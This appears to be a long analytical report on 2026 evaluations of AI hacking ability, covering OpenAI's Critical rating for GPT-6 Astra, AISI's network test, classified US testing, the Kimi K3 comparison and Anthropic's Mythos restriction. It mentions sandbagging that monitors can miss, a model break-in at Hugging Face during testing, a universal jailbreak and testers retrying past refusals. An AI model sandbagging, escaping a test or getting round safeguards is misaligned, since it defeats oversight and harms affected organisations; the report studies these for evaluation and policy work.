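| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The difficulty labels are rough. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did slightly worse on Easy challenges than on Medium or Hard ones. Irregular has to estimate difficulty before anyone knows whether a target has a usable flaw, and it adjusts the estimates afterwards. It therefore advises reading results across the whole suite, and comparing models only if they ran on the same version of the suite at the same time. GPT-6 Astra's 39% on Hard challenges is good evidence of progress over Sol, but weaker evidence of how hard a target the model can break.

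Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One browser challenge that the model solved ran without the sandbox, the barrier that normally keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. The seven failures on Elite challenges are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that could solve 41% of such challenges would fail seven in a row about one time in 40.

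Irregular's findings don't contradict OpenAI's, since the targets and conditions differed. For example, OpenAI's expert-led tests had public internet access, while Irregular's runs did not. But Irregular's findings make the word "many" in the Critical definition important. OpenAI's public evidence of complete attacks on hardened software covers one browser and one operating system, both very widely used. The model also broke 10 of 22 targets in an internal test made up almost entirely of zero-days. It is reasonable to conclude that the ability extends to many hardened systems, but this is a judgement based on a few examples.

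### What AISI's network test adds

The second condition for Critical, a complete attack on a hardened target given a general goal, had less direct support at the time of release. The main evidence for it came in December 2026, when AISI published its results on Zero Energy, a network it had spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

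Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful runs had a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successful runs had medians of $429 and 42.6 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done on its ranges before. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

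AISI disclosed defects in the test. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, a setup error gave the model a head start by granting it extra access, and no security team was watching the network. Safeguards were also disabled, but that matters less here because the rating concerns the model's ability.

The setup error gave the models some of their access, which weakens the claim that they completed the whole attack. How much this matters depends on how hard the skipped steps were. Getting a first foothold can be the hardest part of attacking a well-run network, although models that found their own route through the rest might well have managed it. The comparison with Sol is more reliable. If Sol had the same head start, the error cannot explain why it failed and the newer models succeeded. But Critical is an absolute level, and a model can beat an older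 one without reaching it. Repeating a few runs on the corrected network would resolve most of the uncertainty.

The lack of human defenders is probably the more serious problem. A typical run lasted most of a day or longer, which gives a competent security team time to notice an intruder. Irregular's tests of evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, also found almost no progress, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 52% and Sol 51%. Zero Energy therefore shows that the models can get through a network's built-in defences, but not that they can do so while people try to stop them. OpenAI's definition leaves open whether "hardened" includes human defenders. Meta's threshold, taking over a company network that follows best practice, fits this test better.

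Repeating an attack on one network doesn't show how a model would perform on others. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts on Zero Energy, which shows that it is reliable there, but another network may have no flaw it can find.

AISI's result gives the second condition moderate support. The rating would be the same without it, because either condition is enough and OpenAI's case in September relied mainly on zero-days. The result may matter more to defenders than to the rating. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus" for all of them.

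### The case for acting on "cannot rule out"

In August, OpenAI applied new measures when it could no longer exclude the Critical level, without first establishing that the model had reached it. A general rule of this kind rests on four premises:

1. A weak result rarely proves that a model lacks an ability.
2. A highly capable model can do harm before the developer has finished testing it.
3. Acting too late at this level would cost more than acting too early.
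4. The developer can relax the measures if better evidence shows that the model is below the level.

If all four are true, a developer should act as soon as the evidence stops excluding the level.

The first premise is well supported, because a small token budget, a poor harness or a refusal can each cause a failure. The Hugging Face break-in supports the second, since it happened during a test. The argument depends most on the third premise, which is harder to check. It is plausible for Critical, where OpenAI plans for scenarios such as an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software and a break-in to the financial system that costs billions. The premise would be much less convincing for a lower level, where the harm is smaller and many more models would be affected.

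The fourth premise is true of most of what OpenAI did in August, because a company can reopen network access or restart paused work, although it cannot recover the lost weeks. The premise is doubtful if measures tend to stay in place once staff have built them. The Astra case doesn't show whether they do, because later evidence confirmed the rating.

Under this rule, an inflated score usually leads to measures that are early or unnecessary. If Astra had produced most of its early results by remembering old flaws, OpenAI would have spent a few weeks on extra security and then lowered its estimate. The harm from such an error is real but limited, provided that someone later checks the score.

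The rule protects much less against scores that are too low, because it applies only when results are strong enough to suggest that a model may have reached the level. If OpenAI had relied on Irregular's tests alone, it could have ruled Critical out because the model had no success against fully hardened targets. Yet the same model broke into an official browser release when it had 41 hours and dozens of assistants. The rule would miss sandbagging for the same reason, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists sandbagging among the behaviours that monitors can miss. The rule therefore works only if the developer is as strict about ruling a level out as about confirming it. A low score should count as a reason to rule a level out only if the test gave the model a fair chance to succeed.

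The main objection to such a rule is that it would make the category uninformative. Nobody can prove that a strong model lacks an ability, so before long companies would be unable to rule out Critical for any leading model. Customers and governments could not tell a proven danger from a suspected one, and staff might stop taking the label seriously.

Developers can best answer this objection by distinguishing between suspecting that a model has reached a level and confirming it, as OpenAI did. In August it said the results were preliminary, and in September it said the model had reached the level. The preliminary label lasted 25 days. A provisional rating stays informative if the developer says which further tests would settle it and by when, but the objection is right if the developer leaves the rating open for a year.

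The category also loses information because Critical is the top of OpenAI's scale. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are both rated Critical, although the newer model completed Zero Energy in little more than a third of the time. Even with better evidence, OpenAI would have to add a higher level or publish measurements alongside the category to show the difference.

### Reasons to report high or low

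A high hacking score can benefit a developer because it suggests that the model is generally capable and appeals to customers who want help finding flaws in their own software. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, for example, listed the model's 100% score on ExploitBench among its achievements, next to its scores in mathematics and reasoning. OpenAI warned in the system card for the same launch that contamination may have inflated the ExploitBench result, but the launch page's sentence about the score does not include this warning.

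This shows that OpenAI promoted a number it had reason to doubt, but not that it inflated the test or chose the Critical rating for publicity. OpenAI built the fresher test, described the contaminated case in detail and published Irregular's result of zero out of seven. AISI, which has nothing to sell, later backed the rating. A company that wanted only prestige would also have accepted serious drawbacks to get it, in the form of delayed work, blocked functions and monitoring that OpenAI says uses significant computing power. OpenAI also warned customers that its new safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

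Developers have a reason to report low scores, because a model just below a threshold can be released sooner, with fewer restrictions and less annoyance for customers. No public evidence shows that OpenAI held down a hacking score to avoid a higher rating, and its conduct with Astra suggests the opposite. The suspicion is still reasonable, because a developer could avoid a higher rating without falsifying anything. It could set a modest token budget, stop testing once the results looked acceptable, or read "many hardened systems" strictly. Each choice would be easy to defend, and outsiders would struggle to tell it from an ordinary effort to limit spending.

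The two incentives also don't have to conflict. A developer would most like to say that its model is extremely capable and its safeguards are strong enough, and OpenAI said both about GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can check much of the capability claim by running their own tests. The safeguards claim is harder to check because OpenAI publishes only a summary of its safeguards report and withholds details that could help attackers. AISI ran its network test with the safeguards off, so that test doesn't show whether they work.

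## Government tests and the classified US threshold

OpenAI's definition of Critical is vague but public. The US government also has a threshold for hacking ability, but the threshold and the tests behind it are classified. Secrecy keeps the test tasks out of models' training data but prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the scores. The US and British governments have published other tests, including a joint comparison of a Chinese model with American ones, and outsiders can check at least part of these.

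### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to do two things.

The first was to build a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' hacking ability and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides this after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates computer security policy at the White House. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn its model's score.

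The order is somewhat unclear about what the NSA director decides. The phrase "such a determination" follows a clause about setting the threshold, so it may refer only to the threshold. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, take it to mean that the director decides which models are covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concludes that the director both sets the threshold and decides which models are covered, and objects to one official doing both with no outside expert to catch errors.

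The second task was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, which get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. News reports often describe the 30 days as a review before public release.

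The order also states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can therefore decline to hand over its model, though it can't refuse the label. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who objects that the NSA applies the label through a benchmark "you can't see or contest".

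The NSA can hardly test an unreleased model without the developer's help. If the developer refuses, the agency could wait and test the public version, but its safeguards might lower the model's score. The order sets no penalty for refusing, but the government has other ways to apply pressure, such as the export controls it used against two Anthropic models in June.

### What is known about the framework

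The White House says it finalised the framework on 1 August, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Officials went over it with companies three days later. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

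Even companies that saw the framework may not have a copy. The September Axios article *Scoop* (2026) reports that the White House shared a draft and companies sent back changes, but that the companies now rely largely on memory. It also reports that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report harm caused by an unreleased model, as happened when OpenAI's models caused harm at Hugging Face.

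Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who had heard about the meetings. They told Axios for its August *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. It excludes open-weight models and says that it does not restrict them after release. During the government's 30 days, the developer's employees would have limited access to the model, and it would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs.

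Nolan adds that the government wants models as close to launch as possible. This avoids the low scores an unfinished version can get. But a launch-ready model usually has its safeguards on, and neither the order nor these accounts mention a version without them. If the government tests only the launch version, refusals could make the model's scores too low.

Thirty days may also be too short. Theo Bearman, a researcher quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, notes that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time developers allow them. The tests themselves can finish within a month (GPT-6 Astra's longest browser attack took 41 hours in all), but experts spend longer preparing a suitable harness, reading transcripts and repeating faulty runs. The government also wants to use the model for defence during the same period.

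The framework was incomplete when the companies saw it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported in mid-August that officials were still working on testing standards and the roles of NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering adding open models.

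In late August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* notes that Kosiba named no participating company and that his remarks left unclear whether the testing programme was fully running. The remarks point to a possible conflict of interest. The NSA also uses AI models in its own work, and labelling a model as covered leads to early government access, so an agency that wants access has a reason to set the threshold low.

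### Who objected, and what has come out since

Critics from several political camps objected within days of the August meeting. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, called the secrecy "baffling". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter AI rules, argued that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, which generally opposes regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who is sponsoring a rival bill, wants a civilian agency to do the work.

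Smaller developers told Nolan they feared customers would prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Leaving open models out of the framework spares their developers a review, but it may also deny them that apparent approval. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework published.

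Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the order classifies only the benchmarking process, not the framework for access and trusted partners. The memorandum quotes an unnamed White House official who seemed to accept this, saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The order does not require the White House to publish the framework, so the court case is about the right to request it.

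The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that the order did not publicly define a covered frontier model and that there were no established criteria for trusted partners. The official statements and leaks of August and September concern the procedure and do not name any model that the NSA has designated or give any score, token budget or error rate from the classified tests.

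### The case for secret tests

The best argument for secrecy is that a model can pass a public test task from memory, as OpenAI suspects GPT-6 Astra sometimes did on ExploitBench. Secret tasks prevent this as long as they stay secret.

Publishing realistic test tasks may also be dangerous. If a task used an unpatched flaw in a power company's software, publishing it would reveal the flaw to attackers. If the threshold were public, a developer could stop improving its harness when the model scored just below it, or train the model to fail a few of the relevant tasks.

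These arguments don't apply to everything the White House has withheld. Publishing the length of a review or the rules for choosing partners would not help a model memorize an exploit. The Daily Signal's sources said the framework was not published because of national security and because it is still evolving. The second reason is weak, since a government can publish a framework and update it as it changes.

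Classified tests may also be visible to the model's developer. Defense One points out that "access" to a model can mean several things, including use through a service that the company controls. If the government ran classified tasks that way, the developer's computers would process every prompt. To keep the tasks secret, the government would need either a copy of the model on its own machines or a firm agreement about logs.

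### The case against

Reviewers have found weak graders and a misplaced flag in public hacking tests. Classified tests could have the same faults, because nothing suggests that the people who write them make fewer mistakes, and fewer reviewers check their work.

Developers can't contest a result they don't understand. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) argues that a developer should receive the decision, a written explanation with only narrow redactions, and a right of appeal to another authority. She accepts that some technical detail should stay classified.

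De Mooy compares this with older export rules, under which the government published thresholds such as the length of an encryption key but kept its assessment methods secret. Companies could therefore work out their obligations in advance. She wants AI developers to be able to predict, before training ends, whether a model will face review.

That is harder for hacking ability than for encryption. A company chooses the length of an encryption key, but it has to test a model to learn how well the model can hack. The closest equivalent to a limit on key length is a limit on training compute, such as the 10²⁶ operations in an earlier federal rule, because a developer can calculate its compute beforehand. De Mooy warns that compute is only a screen, since later training can make a model more capable without crossing the limit. A published description of the relevant abilities would at least let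 a small developer run similar tests and plan for a possible delay.

### Which errors secrecy and openness make worse

The effect on scores depends on what the government publishes.

| Information | Main risk if public | Main risk if secret |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and solutions | Scores too high, because models memorise them | Faulty tasks and graders go unnoticed, with errors in either direction |
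| Harness, token budget and number of attempts | Little effect on scores | Scores too low, because outsiders can't spot a test that stops too early |
| Threshold | Scores too low, if developers aim just below it | Developers can't prepare |
| Results | Scores too high, if developers compete for them | Scores too low go unchallenged |

Keeping test results private makes errors harder to correct, especially scores that are too low. A developer knows from its own tests roughly what its model can do. It has a reason to dispute a government score that is too high, since the label could delay its release, and a reason to keep quiet about one that is too low. Sharing results only with the developer therefore tends to correct scores that are too high but not those that are too low, and sharing them with nobody corrects neither.

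Secret tasks also don't prevent a model from cheating during the test, so someone still has to read the transcripts.

The government could reduce both kinds of error by keeping current tasks secret while publishing its test conditions, error rates and retired tasks. This would reveal something about what the NSA considers dangerous, but not the solutions to current tasks. Some proposals go further and would bring in outside assessors with security clearances.

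### The public test of Kimi K3

CAISI, the American civilian test centre, used to publish many of its results. In late 2025, for example, it reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model and still behind the leading American models.

In June 2026, news reports said that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. US Senator Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre keep publishing where possible, partly because its public tests showed how Chinese models compared with American ones (Budd, 2026). Four weeks later, CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3. No public evidence shows that the letter led to its publication.

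The assessment appeared on 23 July, a week after Kimi K3's release and shortly before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. The two institutes ran ExploitBench and "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company attack. They also tested GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June. The results in the table come from NIST, except for the American average on ExploitBench, which comes from *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* by the news aggregator ThreatCluster, and GLM-5.2's lack of full exploits, which comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

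| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the most reliable |

The size of the gap varies by row. Kimi K3's 32% came entirely from partial credit. That was more than two-fifths of the American models' average, but Kimi K3 produced none of the complete exploits that an attacker would want. On the network, it got about 60% as far as the American models and completed the attack once.

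The samples are small, so the true success rates are uncertain. Zero successes on 41 flaws is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9% on similar flaws. One success in ten attempts at the network is compatible with a rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. That one success shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, and NIST concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gives it initial access.

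### How one benchmark became an overall score

The two institutes also placed Kimi K3 on a chart of overall hacking ability. They used a method inspired by item response theory, which estimates a test-taker's ability and each task's difficulty together, so that solving a hard task counts for more. In its simplest form,

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 10^{(\theta-d)/400}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the model solves a task, $\theta$ is the model's ability and $d$ is the task's difficulty, both in points. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model that solves half of a set of equally difficult tasks would solve about 91% of them if it gained 400 points.

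This method can compare models that took different tests, if the tests share enough tasks or models. But it assumes that one number describes a model's ability on all of them. Kimi K3's estimate came from ExploitBench alone, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. NIST therefore gives it a wider confidence interval than the other models' estimates, which drew on several areas of hacking.

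If Kimi K3 is unusually weak at browser exploits, its overall score is too low, and neither a wider interval nor more runs of ExploitBench would correct that. Kimi K3 came closer to the American models on the network test, which is slight evidence of such a weakness. A full set of tests on the published weights would settle the question.

### How unequal conditions distort a comparison

A gap between two countries' models combines the errors in both scores. In the notation used earlier, with $A$ for the score a model would earn under the stated conditions and $B$ for systematic error, the measured gap is on average

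$$G = (A_{US} - A_{CN}) + (B_{US} - B_{CN})$$

When comparing two models, treating them equally matters more than eliciting their full abilities. If the test makes both scores five points too low, the gap between them is still right, but if it lowers only the Chinese score by five points, the gap is five points too wide.

In AISI's tests, one recent model's time horizon was about six times as long with a budget of 50 million tokens as with 2.5 million. AISI estimates that time horizons double every 4.7 months. At that pace, if a tester gave a Chinese model the smaller budget and an equally capable American model the larger one, the Chinese model would appear to be about a year behind.

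The Kimi K3 assessment avoids this on the network, where the standard limit was 100 million tokens. NIST does not give a token budget for ExploitBench, so readers can't check that half of the comparison. For a separate study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI reran its narrower tasks with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. Each open model still matched the same closed models, which is good evidence that the lag of four to five months on those tasks didn't depend on the smaller budget.

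Models given the same token budget can cost very different amounts to run. UK AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attack on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. Those extra attempts would narrow the gap only on tasks where the cheaper model sometimes succeeds.

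**Harnesses.** UK AISI did no special work to get the best out of the open models and says this probably made their scores slightly too low. A weak harness can make a model's lag look much longer. AISI estimates that time horizons double every 4.7 months, so a harness that halved a Chinese model's time horizon would make a true lag of four months look like 8.7 months.

The institutes disabled the American models' system-level safeguards, and the safeguards of Kimi K3, the Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting the attacks. This is a reasonable way to compare the models' capabilities, but it is a poor guide to what a criminal can get. The public versions of the American models have their safeguards on, while anyone with Kimi K3's weights can remove its refusals. For a criminal, the gap between the models is therefore probably smaller than in the tests, and Kimi K3 may be more useful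 on some tasks.

Leaving the American models' safeguards on would have understated the gap in ability between American and Chinese models, and counting the Chinese models' refusals as failures would have overstated it. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused UK AISI's tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again.

ExploitBench uses publicly known flaws, so a model trained later, or on more security writing, may have memorized more of them. If the American models memorized more, the gap in ability to work out new exploits is narrower than the scores suggest. The assessment does not separate memorization from skill for any of the models. A test on newer flaws, like the one OpenAI built for GPT-6 Astra, would make the comparison fairer.

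### Policies that depend on the size of the gap

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix security flaws in their systems before attackers get a similar model without safeguards. UK AISI put the lag at four to seven months for the open models it tested before Kimi K3, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If the Chinese models' scores are too low, defenders have less time than they think.

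The case for excluding open models from the American framework also depends on how far behind they are. Campus Technology says the exclusion becomes harder to justify as they catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same ones. A voluntary American scheme couldn't compel Moonshot to submit a model, but the government could test the published weights without asking, as AISI does.

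Axios reports that the Commerce Department also considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would bar them from getting American technology without a licence, and that the NSA and the National Cyber Director's office considered advising against the use of Chinese models. The case for treating these models as an urgent hacking threat is stronger if they are close behind American ones. But a narrow gap also makes delays to American models more costly, since customers could switch to a Chinese model that is almost as good.

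The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, wants the world to adopt American open models. He said so on the day the White House told developers that its testing programme would leave out open-weight models, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). If American open models become as capable as closed ones, the programme will miss them too.

No public evidence shows that the Kimi K3 result changed any of these policies. The White House presented its exclusion of open models less than two weeks after the institutes published the result, but no report on the framework connects the two. There is also no public evidence that a test result led to the government's request in June that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House had previewed the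 model's abilities, but cites no test score or threshold behind the request.

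## Release and export decisions in 2026

More is publicly known about three other decisions. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 widely that spring, although AISI measured the two models' hacking ability at about the same level. In June, the US government put export controls on two newer Anthropic models and lifted the controls 18 days later.

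One way to judge how much the scores mattered is to ask whether each decision would have changed if the scores had been a third higher or lower. Any answer to this hypothetical question is an inference.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, only selected organisations would get the model, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. The organisations included Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

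Anthropic's main evidence was a list of discoveries. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. The model also combined several Linux flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to full control.

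Zero-days are good evidence of skill because the model can't have memorised flaws that nobody had reported. But outsiders could check few of the model's zero-days. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that more than 99% of the flaws had no fix yet, so describing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published digital fingerprints of some findings, which it can later use to prove that it had them in April. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Anthropic sends its most serious findings for review first, so the other reports may be less reliable.

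In a test on Firefox, Mythos Preview turned flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits 181 times. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the test as 250 trials without the browser's process sandbox and some of its other defences.

Nearly all the successful runs used the same two flaws, so the 181 successes are better evidence that Mythos Preview is reliable than that it can exploit many different flaws. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. It used four different flaws across the two versions of the test, while Opus 4.6 used one. Removing the flaws also raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had kept trying the two flaws because it recognised them as promising, but could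 not exploit them. The original test therefore probably understated Sonnet's ability and exaggerated the gap between it and Mythos Preview.

Ordinary benchmarks added little information. Mythos Preview had saturated Cybench, solving every task Anthropic ran. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from a description, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Opus 4.6. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues later wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that the model's ability to write exploits had been a primary reason for the restriction, and that no public exploit benchmark had been hard enough to measure that ability at the time.

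Anthropic's leaders restricted the model on their own judgement, relying mostly on evidence that had not been converted into benchmark scores. No capability threshold forced the decision, and Anthropic states in the system card that the restriction did not come from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework.

### Epoch AI's review

Two harder exploit-writing benchmarks appeared within weeks. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model in the same harness achieved it on any. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15.

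Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). Anthropic itself ran some of the tests behind the Mythos Preview result, although the creators of ExploitBench checked its transcripts.

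These benchmarks mostly measure exploit-writing. Epoch AI found no benchmark for detecting flaws in source code that was still hard enough to test the best models, so it looked at how many flaws organisations reported. Together, 21 notable organisations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May.

A better model could explain that rise, but so could more searching. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to the project, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much usage. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* reports that Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox with Mythos, compared with 22 in an earlier scan with Opus 4.6, but these counts also depend on both the model's skill and the amount of searching.

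The best evidence against a large gain comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already scanned the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. One unusually well-checked program isn't enough to rule out a large gain, but the very large numbers of flaws found elsewhere may come largely from code that nobody had searched properly.

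Epoch AI concluded that the jump in the ability to exploit flaws was real, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. This supports the restriction better than it supports some of the publicity around it, because Anthropic had worried most about exploit-writing. The two skills also overlap, since a model that can write an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves defenders from chasing false alarms.

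### Would different scores have changed the restriction?

A test error would probably not have changed Anthropic's release decision on Mythos Preview, although that depends on which score was wrong. If CyberGym had been the only evidence, an error that lowered the score by a third would have mattered a great deal, because Mythos Preview would have scored 0.55, below Opus 4.6.

The exploit-writing results leave much more room for error. With a third fewer successes, Mythos Preview would still have had about 121 in the Firefox test, against two for Opus 4.6, and about 105 on ExploitGym, against 15. Errors of this size are realistic, because the choice of grading rule alone changes the ExploitGym result by more than a third. If the grader also accepts exploits that use a different flaw from the one supplied, Mythos Preview's total rises from 157 to 226 and Opus 4.6's from 15 to 36. Mythos Preview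 then still has about six times as many successes as Opus 4.6, down from about ten times.

Higher scores would have changed even less. The Cybench score was already at the maximum, and Anthropic had already ruled out a general release. At most, it might have chosen fewer partners.

### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the model solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The difference was within the margin of error and smaller than the change in Mythos Preview's figure, which AISI had first reported as 73%.

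Reports differ on how GPT-5.5 performed in the network test, "The Last Ones". In early May, The Decoder and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) both reported that it completed the attack in two of ten attempts. Later that month, AISI reported three complete attacks on its own page, without explaining the difference.

The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested matters more than the extra success. Epoch AI points out that some early comparisons used the unfinished version, which was very close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners received the stronger version, which completed the attack twice as often. People who concluded that Anthropic had restricted a model no better than one already on sale were therefore relying partly on the unfinished version's score, which was too low for the model Anthropic restricted. The restricted model also scored clearly higher than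 GPT-5.5 on the exploit-writing benchmarks.

That gap in ability explains only part of the difference in access. Anthropic made its decision three weeks before AISI published the comparison, so the comparison could not have influenced the decision. The two releases also differed in several other ways.

OpenAI strictly limited what the public version of GPT-5.5 would do and offered vetted defenders versions with fewer limits. Anthropic said that it first had to develop safeguards that could block the most dangerous output of a model like Mythos Preview, and that it would test them on a less capable model. It monitored its selected partners for misuse but did not block their requests.

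Axios cites a late-April Wall Street Journal report that the White House had urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access. This can help explain why the restriction lasted, but not why it began.

The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have lacked the computing power to serve the model to everyone, but offers no direct evidence. A shortage would not rule out a genuine safety concern.

OpenAI's safeguards were the weakest part of the case for releasing GPT-5.5 widely, while the capability score was fairly solid by comparison. AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and it worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

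If GPT-5.5's scores had been a third lower, it would have solved about 48% of the expert tasks, roughly the same as Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI would presumably have released it with similar or looser limits. If its scores had been a third higher, it would have solved about 95%. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra to the public despite rating it Critical, so it would probably still have released GPT-5.5, but with tighter limits.

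### One model with two levels of access

Anthropic's next release is clearer evidence that safeguards can matter more than the test score. On 9 June, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic describes them as two configurations of the same new model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block dangerous work in areas such as hacking, and the relevant safeguards are lifted in Mythos 5.

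A test of the underlying model would give the same result for both configurations, so it can't explain why the public got only one of them. It also can't explain why Anthropic was more open in June than in April, because the new model was slightly better at hacking. The new model scored 36.7% on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview.

The safeguards had changed, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch. Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests and output. Anthropic set these to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past the limit would still not reach anything dangerous.

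### The export controls of June 2026

Three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any foreign person to use either model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this was an unprecedented use of export controls, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that night that the company had switched both models off for everyone.

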